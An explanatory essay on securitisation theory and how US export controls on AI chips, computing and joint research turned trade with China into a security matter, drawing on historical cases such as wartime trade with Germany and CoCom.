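# How AI chips, computing and joint research became national security matters between rival states

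## What does it mean to turn trade or research into a security question?

Securitisation is the process by which people present and accept an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures against it seem justified. The term comes from security studies, the branch of international relations that deals with war and national defence. Researchers in Copenhagen developed it around the end of the Cold War, when they were thinking about migration, the environment and the future of a divided Europe. It also applies to commerce and science. Once a government concludes that a computer chip, or a paper by universities in two countries, could help a rival state defeat it, officials begin to decide things that buyers, sellers and professors used to settle among themselves.

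The United States has turned trade and research in artificial intelligence into a security question on a large scale. In October 2022 it restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and the same reasoning has since spread to rented computing, AI models and joint research. To follow these events, readers need to understand the Copenhagen researchers' account of how something becomes a security issue and how export licensing, the main legal tool, works.

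### The Copenhagen School's account

In the 1980s, security scholars argued over how wide their subject should be. Some wanted to keep it to armies and war, while others wanted to add poverty, pollution or migration. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Ole Wæver, then at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, argued that both camps were wrong to treat security as something that exists before anyone talks about it and to assume that more of it is better. He warned that if scholars kept adding topics on those terms, security would end up covering the whole political agenda. He asked instead what makes something a security problem.

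Wæver borrowed his answer from the philosopher John L. Austin, who had noticed that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them. Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory* gives two of Austin's examples, the "I do" of a wedding and the line in a will that leaves a watch to a brother. Philosophers call these speech acts, and judge them by whether they work rather than whether they are true. Whether "I do" works depends on the right people saying it in the right setting. Wæver argued that saying "security" is also a speech act. By applying the word to some development, a representative of the state claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to stop it.

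In 1995 Wæver defined a security problem as whatever elites declared to be one, which gave nearly all the power to the speaker. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, established what others call the Copenhagen School. It set out a general model that gave the audience a role too. In this model, a securitising actor (whoever makes the claim) tells an audience that something threatens the survival of a referent object, and asks the audience to tolerate an emergency measure in response.

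Each of these terms is broad. The securitising actor is often a minister or a president, but Baele and Thomson also list bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups. The referent object is the thing said to be in danger, and people must think it has a right to survive. Usually it is the state. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, adds other examples: an industry or a whole economy, a nation or a religious community, the climate, even a single local species. Naming the referent object is useful because it raises the questions E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* lists, which are security for whom, from what, and by whom. With chips, the answer to "for whom" varies widely. A speaker may mean the country's survival, its military lead over a rival, or the health of its chip industry, and these don't always call for the same policy.

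The audience is whoever has to go along with the claim, which may be the public, a legislature or a small circle of officials and generals. This is probably the least developed part of the model. In *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, Stritzel (2007) complained that the Copenhagen School never made clear which audience matters when there are several, or how an observer can tell that an audience has been persuaded. He also asked whether a model built on persuasion fits a dictatorship. Both points matter for AI chips, because the possible audiences include Congress, allied governments and the chip companies, and the rival is a one-party state that makes securitising moves of its own.

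An emergency measure is a step outside normal procedure. Democracies seldom go as far as martial law, so Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, proposed a more realistic test for them. A measure is exceptional if the legislature passes a new law to deal with the threat, if it grants new emergency powers, or if the government uses its existing security machinery on a new kind of problem. A first control on a commercial chip would meet the third condition.

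Buzan and his co-authors placed every public issue on a scale from non-political to politicised to securitised. The state takes no interest in non-political matters, and it handles politicised ones through budgets, laws and open argument. A claim of mortal danger exempts securitised issues from the ordinary rules. An issue's place on the scale need not match the harm it does. Critical Legal Thinking points out that traffic kills many more people each year than terrorism, yet societies accept road deaths as a fact of life and have fought wars and suspended civil rights over terrorism. Issues can also return to ordinary politics. The school calls this desecuritisation and generally prefers it, arguing that emergency treatment shuts down debate.

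A claim that something threatens survival is only a securitising move. Anyone can make one, and many fail. The 1998 book gives more than one account of what makes a move succeed, in passages collected by Floyd. In one, securitisation has three components: an existential threat, emergency action, and a change in relations between the parties as someone breaks free of the rules. In another, somebody must have argued that there is an existential threat, but nobody need adopt an emergency measure. In a third, the audience decides. Floyd reconciles these accounts by treating an issue as securitised once the relevant audience accepts the threat, and the securitisation as successful when exceptional measures follow. A securitisation can succeed in this sense without making the country any safer. Scholars still dispute how well such a test works for economic matters, where the measures tend to look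 like routine administration.

The book names three facilitating conditions, quoted by Stritzel, that help a move succeed. The first is that the claim follows what the school calls the grammar of security, which means saying that survival is at stake, time is short, and the issue must come before everything else. The second is the speaker's position. A defence secretary who warns of a military threat starts with an authority that a blogger lacks. The third is the nature of the threat itself. A processor that can guide a missile is easier to present as dangerous than a shipment of soybeans. These conditions only make success more likely. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, distinguishes them from the strict conditions that Austin attached to a speech act such as a wedding, which hasn't taken place unless they are met.

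Vuori also argues that a speech act can change people's rights and duties, as a wedding does whatever the guests feel about it, though studies of securitisation often concentrate on whether a speech frightened its listeners. Export licensing is a clear case of such a change. Under a licence rule, a company that could otherwise sell abroad unless some law forbade it may not sell until an official agrees.

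### How an export control works

In the United States the official usually works for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 empowers BIS to regulate exports and to list controlled goods and organisations, according to Thomson Reuters. Most American agencies must publish a proposed rule and invite comments before putting it into force, but the Act exempts BIS from this requirement. Ordinary export control law therefore allows BIS to depart from normal procedure without a declared emergency.

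The rules are the Export Administration Regulations, and BIS's *Part 734* sets their scope. In the version in force in August 2026, they apply to everything in the United States, including goods in transit, and to everything of American origin anywhere in the world. *Part 734* exempts some items, including printed books, children's picture books and sheet music.

Not every item subject to the regulations needs a licence. The first step is to check the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive goods, software and technology in which each entry has a code. Many entries are dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. Anything subject to the regulations but not on the list is classed as EAR99, and most of it can be exported without a licence. Whether a particular sale needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who is buying it and what they will do with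 it.

When a sale does need a licence, the outcome depends largely on the review policy BIS has set for that kind of case. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse by default, and the applicant has to show why this sale should be an exception. Companies often don't bother to apply. Under case-by-case review, officials have no default and weigh each application on its facts, such as the strength of the chip and the identity of the customer. A government can therefore open or close a trade by moving a product from one policy to the other, without changing the control list.

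BIS restricts some exports because of who the buyer is. Its Entity List names foreign organisations it considers a risk. An exporter needs a licence to send them goods that other customers in the same country might receive without one, and BIS usually refuses it. Listed organisations could get round the restrictions by buying through subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later it suspended the extension for a year. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes the suspension as part of a trade deal with China. The two governments had therefore bargained over a measure that BIS adopted on security grounds.

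American rules also apply to many goods made abroad, in two ways. The simpler one depends on how much of a product's value comes from controlled American parts. A foreign product generally falls outside the regulations if those parts make up no more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent if it is going to one of a few of the most heavily restricted countries, which do not include China. A German firm that assembles a $100,000 measuring instrument with $20,000 of controlled American components could normally send it to China without American permission, but not to Iran. For some products the allowance is zero. Certain chipmaking machines going to China fall under the rules if they contain even one American integrated circuit of a listed type, though BIS exempts some exporting countries.

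The other route depends on how a product was made rather than what it contains. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* can subject a foreign product to American law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is. A chip made in Taiwan may contain no American parts and still need an American licence, because the machines that etched it derive from American technology. Few advanced chips are made without such machines, so the United States can restrict sales between two foreign companies.

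Sharing knowledge can also count as an export, even when nobody leaves the country. The definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* includes releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This is usually called a deemed export, because the law treats the knowledge as if it had gone to that person's home country. Boston College's *Key Definitions* defines the home country as the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Letting someone read a blueprint is enough to count as a release, according to Stanford's *Deemed Export* (2021), as is a conversation or hands-on practice under an expert's guidance.

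The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or to people with protected status, such as refugees. It mostly affects foreign students, visiting researchers and engineers on work visas, and BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities first among the typical users of these licences. Universities have a large exemption, however, because published information, the content of catalogue courses and the results of fundamental research (research meant for open publication) are generally not subject to the regulations. A professor can therefore lecture on chip design to foreign students, but may need a licence to show one of them a company's confidential process manual.

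### An invented chip sale

Suppose Calder, an imaginary chip designer in California, agrees to sell 10,000 AI processors to Tarn, an imaginary data-centre company in a rival state. The two sides haggle over price and delivery dates. No official takes an interest, so the sale is non-political on the school's scale.

Then a senator complains that American start-ups can't buy enough of Calder's chips and proposes a tax on foreign orders. Calder's lobbyists object, newspapers take sides, and a committee schedules a hearing. The sale is now politicised, but everyone is still following the usual rules.

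At the hearing, the Commerce Secretary changes the subject. She says that Tarn's data centre will train targeting software for the rival's navy, that the United States could lose its military lead within three years, and that there is no time for trade talks. This is a securitising move, in which the secretary is the securitising actor and the military lead is the referent object. All three facilitating conditions favour her. Her claim has the right form, with survival at stake and a deadline. She holds high office and sees intelligence reports that her listeners don't. The chip is dual-use, and the rival's navy is known to be buying drones.

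Her audience is the committee, the White House and the government of the allied country where Calder's chips are made. If they are not persuaded, her move fails and the argument about the tax resumes. If they accept what she says, BIS takes the emergency measure. It adds processors of this class to the Commerce Control List, requires a licence to export them to the rival state, with a presumption of denial, and puts Tarn on the Entity List. Calder applies for a licence anyway and BIS refuses. A contract that was legal when signed is now illegal to fulfil, and the securitisation has succeeded.

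The refusal affects more than this one sale. Calder cannot avoid it by shipping directly from the overseas factory, because the foreign direct product rules apply there. If BIS has listed the design technology along with the chip, Calder also needs a licence before it can show the next blueprint to an engineer in its California office who is a citizen of the rival state and has only a work visa.

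Securitisation theory describes how people establish something as a threat, and it does not rule on whether the threat is real. It would therefore describe Tarn's story the same way whether or not he was really working for the navy. The secretary could have had excellent intelligence, honestly misread it, or made the whole thing up to please one of Calder's competitors. As Stritzel explains, the Copenhagen School deliberately moved its attention from whether a threat claim is true to what the claim does. Facts matter only through the third facilitating condition, where they make a claim easier or harder to believe.

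A securitised threat can still be real, although the school's own leanings encourage the view that it must be a sham. Wæver warned that those in power can always try to securitise an issue to gain control over it, and his preference for desecuritisation gives most readers the impression that securitising is bad. Some critics answer that climate change, for one, is dangerous enough to deserve emergency treatment. The model can't settle that argument or the similar one about chips. Settling the one about chips takes evidence about what a rival's armed forces can do with the chips and whether refusing a licence actually stops them from getting any.

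## How can one tell that a security framing has taken over an economic matter?

The shift to a security framing is easy to spot in the invented chip sale, because a minister makes a speech and a ban follows. It is harder to spot in real economic policy, because governments cite national security when they impose tariffs, rescue banks or stockpile grain, and would have taken some of these measures anyway. The Copenhagen School offers limited help with such cases, since its founders were unsure whether economics belonged in their theory as a separate subject.

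### Why the founders doubted economic security

The 1998 book by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde sorts security into five sectors: military, political, societal, environmental and economic. Each sector groups cases and should have its own threats and referent objects. Scholars have written very little about the economic sector, despite writing a great deal about the other four. In *Evidence of securitization in the economic sector of security in Europe?*, Floyd (2019) reexamined the book's chapter on the economic sector to find out why. She found the chapter speculative, with no firm answer on whether the sector can stand alone.

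One doubt came from how markets work, since competition allows firms to ruin each other. The founders wrote that "insecurity is a basic feature of life in a market economy". A bankruptcy may be a catastrophe for the owners and staff, but few people in a liberal economy think the firm had a right to survive, and a referent object needs that kind of acceptance. The founders made an exception for a bank or company whose collapse would bring down the whole economy. For a state, a threat to the essential quality of its existence is enough, even if it doesn't face extinction, but they thought that in economic matters only a threat to supplies from abroad qualified. Trade deficits and foreign competition, which governments often complain about, fall short.

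The founders also suspected that much "economic security" is about the survival of something other than the economy. A state that runs out of money can't maintain its army, which is a military danger. If hardship leads to protests that threaten the regime, the danger is political. The American chip controls look like an example, since they are commercial measures driven largely by military fears.

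Floyd objects that the founders contradict themselves. If a threat is whatever speakers and audiences agree to treat as one, theorists should not decide in advance that firms don't qualify. She adds that the chapter hardly discusses countermeasures, although elsewhere the founders allow a military response to move a dispute over migration or scarce resources into the military sector. A commercial response should then also have some bearing on how a dispute is classified. Her most convincing case would combine an economic threat, an economic referent object and an economic countermeasure.

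Floyd is right on the theory's own terms, but the founders' doubt is still useful as a prediction. If a single firm has a weak claim to survive, people who want to protect it will tend to speak for the state instead. Floyd mentions Donald Trump's tariffs on steel and aluminium. He justified them with a Commerce Department finding that imported metal was degrading the American industrial base, which carried more weight than a steelmaker's lost sales would have.

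### Four tests of success

Floyd suspects that scholars neglected the economic sector because they could find no cases dramatic enough for the original theory. Whether such cases exist depends on how success is defined, and she compares several definitions.

The founders' own test is the hardest to pass, at least in its three-part version, which ends with someone breaking free of the rules. An analyst applying it to trade would look for a rule that already bound the government, and then for a breach of it. The few economic countermeasures in the founders' chapter are of this kind: protectionism and violations of the GATT (the main treaty on trade in goods).

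In *When securitization fails*, Salter (2011) looks for new or emergency powers held by whoever raised the alarm. The evidence would be in statutes, executive orders and legal opinions. Continuing an old policy doesn't count, but letting junior officials make a decision that the centre used to make does. Salter also counts new readings of old law. When lawyers for the Bush administration argued that existing law already allowed harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects, he treated their opinions as a real change because nobody had adopted them before. It would also count if trade officials reinterpreted an old statute to cover a new product.

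Sarah Léonard proposed a milder standard in a 2010 article on Frontex, the European Union's border agency. She asks whether a measure is out of the ordinary, meaning that nobody has applied it to this issue in this political setting before, even if it is common elsewhere. A tool that police have used for decades would therefore count the first time a government applied it to university exchanges.

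For Floyd, securitisation succeeds when the person who made the threat claim, or someone under that person's authority, changes behaviour and cites the claim to justify the change. The change doesn't have to reach any level of severity, so this test is less demanding than the three kinds of exceptional measure she described in 2016. The analyst has to document the claim, the action and the justification, in that sequence. The justification can be an internal instruction rather than a public statement, which matters when governments don't explain their decisions publicly.

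She applied the three looser tests to two events from 2013. In the first, Ukraine was preparing to sign an association agreement with the European Union, while Russia wanted Ukraine in the customs union it led with Belarus and Kazakhstan. Russia held up Ukrainian lorries at the border and banned some Ukrainian goods, and the state-controlled gas company Gazprom threatened to call in old debts. Vladimir Putin's economic adviser, Sergei Glazyev, called signing a "suicidal step" and warned that Russia might stop recognising Ukraine as a state. Ukraine's president then refused to sign.

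The second event was the rescue of Cyprus, whose banks had lent Greek borrowers the equivalent of 160 per cent of Cypriot national income. European lenders and the International Monetary Fund agreed to help, but large depositors at one failed bank had to bear part of the cost. To stop other depositors from emptying their accounts, Cyprus suspended payments abroad and let travellers take only €3,000 in cash out of the country per trip. The year before, the president of the European Central Bank had promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro.

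| Test | What the analyst looks for | Russia and Ukraine | Cyprus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzan and colleagues | Claim of existential threat, then emergency action that breaks rules | Not met | Not met |
| Salter | New or emergency powers for the executive | Not met | Not met |
| Léonard | A measure new to this issue in this setting | Not met | Met |
| Floyd | Action justified by the earlier threat claim | Met | Met |

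Russia fails Salter's test because its executive needed no new powers. It fails Léonard's because it had done this before, for instance in 2006, when it banned wine and mineral water from Georgia and Moldova. In Cyprus the lenders needed no new powers either, since European treaties forbid restrictions on moving capital between member states but already allow exceptions for public policy and public security. The levy on depositors and the capital controls pass Léonard's test because they were new to the eurozone. Floyd notes that, oddly, identical controls in a second eurozone country would not pass.

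Floyd concludes that her own test works best and that the economic sector deserves to stay. Two illustrative cases can't establish that much, because a test that finds securitisation where the others find little may be more sensitive or may be too lax. The timing also weakens some of her evidence. She quotes Putin calling the agreement "a major threat" to the Russian economy, but Al Jazeera reported this on 27 November 2013, several days after Kyiv had suspended its preparations to sign. Glazyev's warnings are better evidence. In the Cypriot case, the promise to save the euro came months earlier and concerned the whole currency, so it explains the general mood better than it explains a levy on one bank's depositors. Anyone who uses Floyd's test needs to check the dates carefully and confirm that the justification refers to the same threat.

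### Exception and routine

The Cypriot case suggests a general problem with treating broken rules as the sign that a security framing has taken over. Economic law often includes emergency exceptions, so a government that wants to restrict capital or exports on security grounds can usually find a clause that allows it, as BIS can when it skips public comment.

Researchers on migration met the same difficulty and developed a second account of how security works. Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, calls the founders' account the logic of exception and the newer one the logic of routine. Didier Bigo, the central figure in the newer account, holds that security need not involve survival or urgency. He argues that police, border guards and other professionals produce it through ordinary office decisions, which spread unease and confirm these professionals' role as protectors. Huysmans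 (2011), in *What's in an act?*, calls the practices and devices involved "little security nothings", each too banal to look like a political act. Tugba Basaran, whose work is summarised by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) in *'Securitization' revisited*, studied the waiting zones where airports hold migrants. She also found routine at work, since governments often create such apparently exceptional places through the most ordinary legislation.

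Licensing fits this account well. Nobody has to argue that survival is at stake when an application comes in, because whoever wrote the rule already decided what counts as dangerous. The official who handles it may have no view on the rival state and may refuse another application the same day. An analyst who waited for a dramatic announcement could miss years of these routine refusals.

Bourbeau's example is the detention of migrants in France. In 1992 the French parliament passed a law recognising detention, which was already in use. Interior ministers were warning that uncontrolled migration endangered the nation, even though asylum applications had fallen from 61,000 in 1989 to 29,000 in 1992. A new government softened the language in 1997, but detention kept growing. The number of detainees rose from about 3,900 in 1992 to more than 7,000 in 1998, and in 2003 parliament raised the maximum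 stay from 20 days to 32. A drop in alarming speeches is therefore poor evidence that a matter has returned to ordinary politics.

A serious weakness of the logic of routine, which Bourbeau acknowledges, is that it gives little guidance on which practices are about security. A customs officer who checks the paperwork on a shipment of cheese is also following a routine, but nobody would call that securitisation. Routine also explains continuity better than change, so it can't easily explain why an office approved a sale one year and refused it the next. The logic of exception identifies turning points but neglects the slow accumulation of practices. Bourbeau advises scholars to ask how the two logics reinforce each other instead of which comes first. For export controls, this means examining both the decision that changed a rule and the years of licensing that follow, and expecting the licensing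 to outlast the original argument for it.

### The dispute over audience and context

Others share Stritzel's complaint that the founders never said which audience matters. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, argues that they left both the audience and the facilitating conditions so vague that these hardly belong to the theory. He adds that by concentrating on the moment when a leader speaks, they miss threats that build up gradually and can't explain why one warning persuades people when another doesn't. Balzacq (2005) doubts that the speech act model suits real situations, partly because many people who invoke security don't mean what they say. He sees a securitising move as closer to strategic persuasion, with a result that depends on the setting, the listeners' dispositions and each side's power.

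Later work has made the audience easier to identify. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka recommend looking for the enabling audience, the one that empowers someone to act. They distinguish formal permission from moral support, using Paul Roe's study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to win over the public but won the vote in Parliament, and the invasion went ahead. Salter distinguishes four settings (popular, elite, technocratic and scientific) and argues that a claim can succeed in one and fail in another. Officials and technologists at the Pentagon supported a plan to search public and private records for signs of terrorism, but the wider public rejected the plan after learning of it.

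Floyd goes further and leaves the audience out of her test. She says audiences can make securitisation more or less likely, but whether it has happened depends on a change in behaviour. This suits trade policy, where an agency often already has the authority to act and needs no new vote. But the test also leaves out useful information. If an export control depends on allied governments whose companies make the same machines, their refusal to cooperate can defeat it even after the agency has acted and given its reasons.

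Vuori answers McDonald and Balzacq on context by arguing that a theory names the relations between its parts, and that whoever applies it has to supply the local detail. A model that contained every country's history and institutions would be a set of separate descriptions, useless for comparing countries. He also reports Wæver's political worry that if circumstances alone produce securitisation, nobody is responsible for it, whereas the theory was meant to hold speakers responsible for choosing to make a security claim.

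The most practical way to judge whether a particular audience accepted a security framing is probably to identify the people who could have stopped the measure and see what they did. Silence from a legislature that could have intervened is weak evidence of consent. A recorded vote, an allied government's matching rule or a court's refusal to intervene is stronger evidence.

### A checklist, and a hard objection to it

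An analyst can put five questions to any economic measure that a government defends on security grounds.

1. **Who speaks?** Find the person or office that made the claim, the date, and what they stood to gain.
2. **What is threatened?** Write down the referent object in the speaker's own terms, and note whether the claim concerns its survival or some lesser harm.
3. **Who must accept?** Separate those who can authorise or block the measure from those whose approval is merely welcome.
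4. **What changes?** Check for a justification that refers back to the claim, then for novelty, new powers and broken rules. The more of these are present, the further the framing has gone.
5. **What would show that it had failed?** Look for a claim that led to no action, an audience that refused, a measure already planned for other reasons, or officials who traded it away for a commercial concession.

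The fourth question starts from Floyd's loose criterion, which critics can object is far too broad. Suppose a food agency finds that a brand of baby milk is contaminated. Its director warns that the milk could kill infants, bans it, and cites the warning as the reason. This meets the criterion because the director has claimed a threat, acted, and used the claim to justify the action. By that standard, most of public health would count as securitisation, as would fire codes and lift inspections.

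Floyd anticipates a version of this objection, taken from Wæver, that her test may blur the line between securitisation and ordinary politics. She answers that the test still identifies a decisive moment, when the speaker acts on the claim. That moment shows when securitisation began, but not that the matter is one of security, since the milk ban has a decisive moment too.

The second question has to make that distinction. The food director says that children may die, but doesn't say that the state or its way of life is at risk, or ask anyone to set ordinary food law aside, so the milk ban is regulation. But requiring a claim about survival also casts doubt on one of Floyd's two cases, Russia's pressure on Ukraine. She accepts that Russia's customs union faced no existential threat, and cites its later growth as evidence. Under the theory, what the speakers said should matter more than how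 the union fared, but a "major threat" to the Russian economy is still less than a threat to survival. The pressure on Ukraine looks more like economic coercion accompanied by alarming language. Her other case, Cyprus, is stronger because European leaders did speak as though the euro might not survive, although the link between those words and the particular measures remains loose.

Tariffs are harder to classify than milk. A trade minister might say that cheap foreign steel will leave the country unable to arm itself in a war, and tax imports on that ground. The answers to the first four questions would all point to securitisation. But the minister may have promised steelworkers the same tariff a year earlier, or may lift it when the exporting country agrees to buy more wheat. Either fact would suggest that the minister used the security claim for legal authority but acted to protect jobs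 or gain bargaining power. Public speeches won't reveal the minister's actual motive, so the analyst needs earlier drafts of the measure, records of lobbying and the terms on which the minister was willing to drop it.

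## When have states treated trade with a rival as a threat?

Comparing governments' many decisions about trade with rivals can show which circumstances lead to restrictions, even if a single minister's motives stay hidden. Restrictions have not always matched the risk of war. Britain sold goods to Germany during the First World War, while in 2019 Japan tightened licensing of chemical exports to South Korea, a country it had no prospect of fighting. International relations scholars offer four main explanations for such choices. None depends on a speaker persuading an audience, so each competes with the securitisation account.

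### Explanations that need no audience

Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield argued in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993) that trade can strengthen a country's military. Trade lets each country concentrate on what it makes best, which frees workers and money, and a government can move some of them into its armed forces. Buyers and sellers ignore this effect because neither of them pays for it, which makes it what economists call an externality, in this case a security externality. Governments have reason to consider it, so they should welcome trade that enriches an ally and dislike trade that enriches an adversary.

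Gowa and Mansfield therefore predicted freer trade within alliances than across them. They expected a stronger effect when two blocs divide the world, because allies then find it harder to switch sides and take the wealth they gained from trade with them. Their data, covering eighty years from 1905, supported both predictions. Other tests have given less support, and *Defense Pacts and International Trade* (Long 2003) describes the findings on alliances and trade as inconsistent. In this explanation, the danger comes from the trade itself, whether or not anyone mentions it, so two governments in the same position should act alike whatever their ministers say.

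Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that great powers act on the trade they expect to have in the future. A state that expects trade to continue has a reason to stay peaceful, and one that expects to be cut off may fight while it still can. He gave critics a numerical example in a collection of reviews (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*). Suppose two self-sufficient states each have an economy of 100. Trade raises one of them to 110, and its industry comes to rely on imports. If its partner then stops selling, its output falls to 85, because it loses the gains from trade and must also rebuild what it gave up. Its dependence on trade is therefore the full drop of 25.

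Copeland's theory predicts that the more dependent state will see danger when it expects to lose supplies. Its efforts to reduce that dependence may alarm the other side, a process Copeland calls a trade-security spiral. His theory is closer to securitisation than Gowa and Mansfield's work is, because a threatening speech can change what a trading partner expects. But Copeland assumes that leaders calculate rationally and care only about national security, and he gives domestic persuasion almost no role.

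Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, study networks rather than pairs of states. Money, data and components tend to pass through a few heavily connected hubs. A state that has legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions that let it use that authority, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut a rival off (the "chokepoint effect"). By their account, the United States and its allies could do both with the messages that banks send each other, as long as they agreed. With the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for cutting other countries off.

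This explanation predicts restrictions wherever a state controls a hub that others can't avoid. It better explains why a state can restrict trade than why it would want to. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the practice as exploiting a network position for bargaining advantage, which suggests one way to recognise it. A government that wants leverage would probably lift the restriction in return for concessions, while one that fears how a rival's army would use the goods probably would not.

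One explanation is that governments cite security to justify protecting domestic industry. The Trump administration cited national security for its 2018 tariffs on Chinese goods, including semiconductors. Donnelly (2023), in *Semiconductor and ICT Industrial Policy in the US and EU*, judges that the tariffs were instead a response to complaints about dumping, meaning the sale of subsidised goods at unfairly low prices. The law the administration used supports his view, since Congress wrote Section 301 of the Trade Act to deal with unfair trade practices.

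If states restrict trade to protect domestic producers, they should put up barriers against imports, especially where well-organised producers are losing sales. This motive explains export controls less well, because those controls take customers away from domestic firms. A company might welcome a control that keeps a component from a foreign competitor, but exporters usually lobby against controls.

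The explanations differ most in what they predict about allies. If security externalities drive policy, a government welcomes the growth of an ally's chip industry. A protectionist government objects to the competition even when it comes from an ally, and a government that holds a chokepoint may use it to pressure an ally in an unrelated dispute. The Copenhagen School would expect an ally to become a threat whenever a speaker could persuade the relevant audience that it was one.

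### Enemies who keep trading

Britain allowed some trade with its enemies in the First World War until 1 October 1918, about six weeks before the Armistice. The security externalities argument should apply easily in war, when the rival is armed, hostile and spending everything it can on fighting. Mariya Grinberg (2021) set out to explain why Britain still allowed this trade in *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*.

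She argues that governments weigh two things for each product. One is its conversion time, which is how long the enemy would need to turn the product, or the money it earns from it, into military strength. The other is the revenue the state would lose by ending the trade, since it has to pay for its defence after the war as well as during it. A government then judges both against how long it expects the war to last and how much is at stake. If the enemy can't convert a product before the fighting ends, selling it does no harm in that war. If the stakes are low, the government won't sacrifice an important industry to win.

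Traded goods differ widely in how long they take to add to a rival's military strength. A gun sold across the battlefield can be used at once. Grinberg found a French commander who sold gunpowder to the Dutch troops besieging him, because he had so much that an accident could have levelled the town. Wheat becomes bread in less than a day, while a bolt takes about 22 months to become part of a finished F-35 fighter, so a good that looks peaceful may help an army sooner than one that looks military.

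Britain planned its policy before the First World War. A government committee set up in 1911 sorted goods into arms, "innocent" goods for purely civilian use, and a disputed group of food and raw materials. The committee wanted to ban raw materials as well as arms, but the Cabinet refused because ministers expected a short war, in which shortages would hurt Germany too late to matter.

Grinberg went through the official notices of banned exports and recorded the date of each ban. She found 966 products that Britain specifically stopped from reaching the enemy at some point. On average, finished goods stayed legal to export for about nine months, intermediate goods for a year, raw materials for a year and a half, and substitute materials for about two years. Military saddles were on the first list. Britain banned the leather for them in October 1914, the metal fittings for harnesses in July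 1915, and the machines for making harnesses only in December 1917. It didn't ban machine guns until February 1915, because its planners had expected a war of movement and thought machine guns were useful mainly in a war of attrition.

How long British leaders expected the war to last also mattered. While they hoped for an early victory in the spring of 1915, they added about 6 products a month to the list of banned products. After those hopes failed, they added about 30 a month. The pattern isn't perfect, since the initial bans came in the opening months, when leaders also expected a short war.

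Officials might have produced some of this sequence without calculating anything, by noticing obvious weapons before obscure machinery. Nobody had measured conversion time in days, so Grinberg had to infer it from a product's place in the supply chain. She also couldn't test the revenue half of her theory product by product. Slow paperwork is a weaker explanation for the changes of pace after bad news from the front, which are probably her best evidence.

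Lobbying made little difference. Lead merchants won a narrower definition of the banned metal but still couldn't export the kinds with military uses. Only London's confectioners clearly succeeded, by persuading officials that there was no demand for their sweets at home.

Public opinion mattered more, though it mainly affected how the policy looked. The committee feared an outcry over trading with the enemy, so it proposed banning direct trade for the first few weeks, when troop movements would have left merchants little transport anyway. Indirect trade through neutral countries mostly continued, and the Board of Trade licensed some direct purchases, especially of German dyes for the textile industry. Although the British public had accepted that Germany was a mortal threat, officials did not treat all trade with it as a threat and still decided product by product which exchanges were dangerous.

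States have traded with their enemies in other wars too. According to Grinberg's 2025 book *Trade in War*, Germany allowed exports of valuable dyes directly to its enemies in 1917 because its leaders believed unrestricted submarine warfare would end the war within six months. Britain again imported German dyes in the Second World War, even as German aircraft bombed it, according to MIT News. Grinberg's chapter on American conflicts covers NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo in 1999, when Washington expected the bombing to last a few days and allowed most trade to continue, then cut it off when the campaign ran past a month.

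Grinberg's theory fits some cases less well. By her own account, the two sides in both the Falklands War of 1982 and the Kargil War of 1999 cut off trade at the start. Both wars were short and limited, so her theory would suggest that the two sides had little to gain from doing so. They may have had little to lose either, or their publics may not have tolerated trade. The second explanation is closer to a securitisation account.

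### A rivalry with no end date

*Trade in War* acknowledges that its theory is hard to apply to peacetime. In war, a government can ignore whatever the enemy gains after the fighting ends. A long rivalry has no such cutoff, so any product with a military use may eventually matter, and an embargo has to continue indefinitely to keep the rival from catching up. Governments also can't blockade a port or search neutral ships in peacetime without risking war, so the target can more easily buy elsewhere.

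This suggests that the securitising move has a function the four explanations leave out. When a speaker warns that a rival will overtake the country in three years, the warning sets a deadline, as a war would have done. Goods that the rival could convert to military use within that time start to look like weapons. The deadline may be a guess, but officials need one before they can decide what to restrict.

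For more than four decades, the Western allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc on the grounds that Western technology would strengthen Soviet forces. In 1949 they set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic goods from the bloc and soon from China. Its lists covered arms, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods, such as advanced machine tools and computers. No treaty bound its members, and any of them could veto a change to the lists or an exception for a particular sale. Washington often wanted to weaken the Soviet economy as a whole, while West European governments, which had more trade to lose, wanted to stop only goods of military value. The Europeans won a large cut in the lists in 1954.

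CoCom is the best case for security externalities, because there were two blocs, the goods had military uses, and allies traded more freely with each other than with the other bloc. Even so, the allies did not treat every Soviet gain from trade as dangerous. The United States sold the Soviet Union large amounts of grain in the 1970s, although cheap food also frees resources for an army. President Carter cancelled sales of 17 million tonnes after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but Argentina then sold the Soviet Union more grain, and American farmers complained. President Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981 because of the Argentine sales and the farmers' votes, although the Soviet Union was no less threatening.

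President Reagan opposed a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and in 1982 he tried to stop European firms from supplying the project with equipment made under American licences. The British and French governments ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and he withdrew the ban within months. Control of the technology gave the United States leverage over the pipeline only if its allies cooperated.

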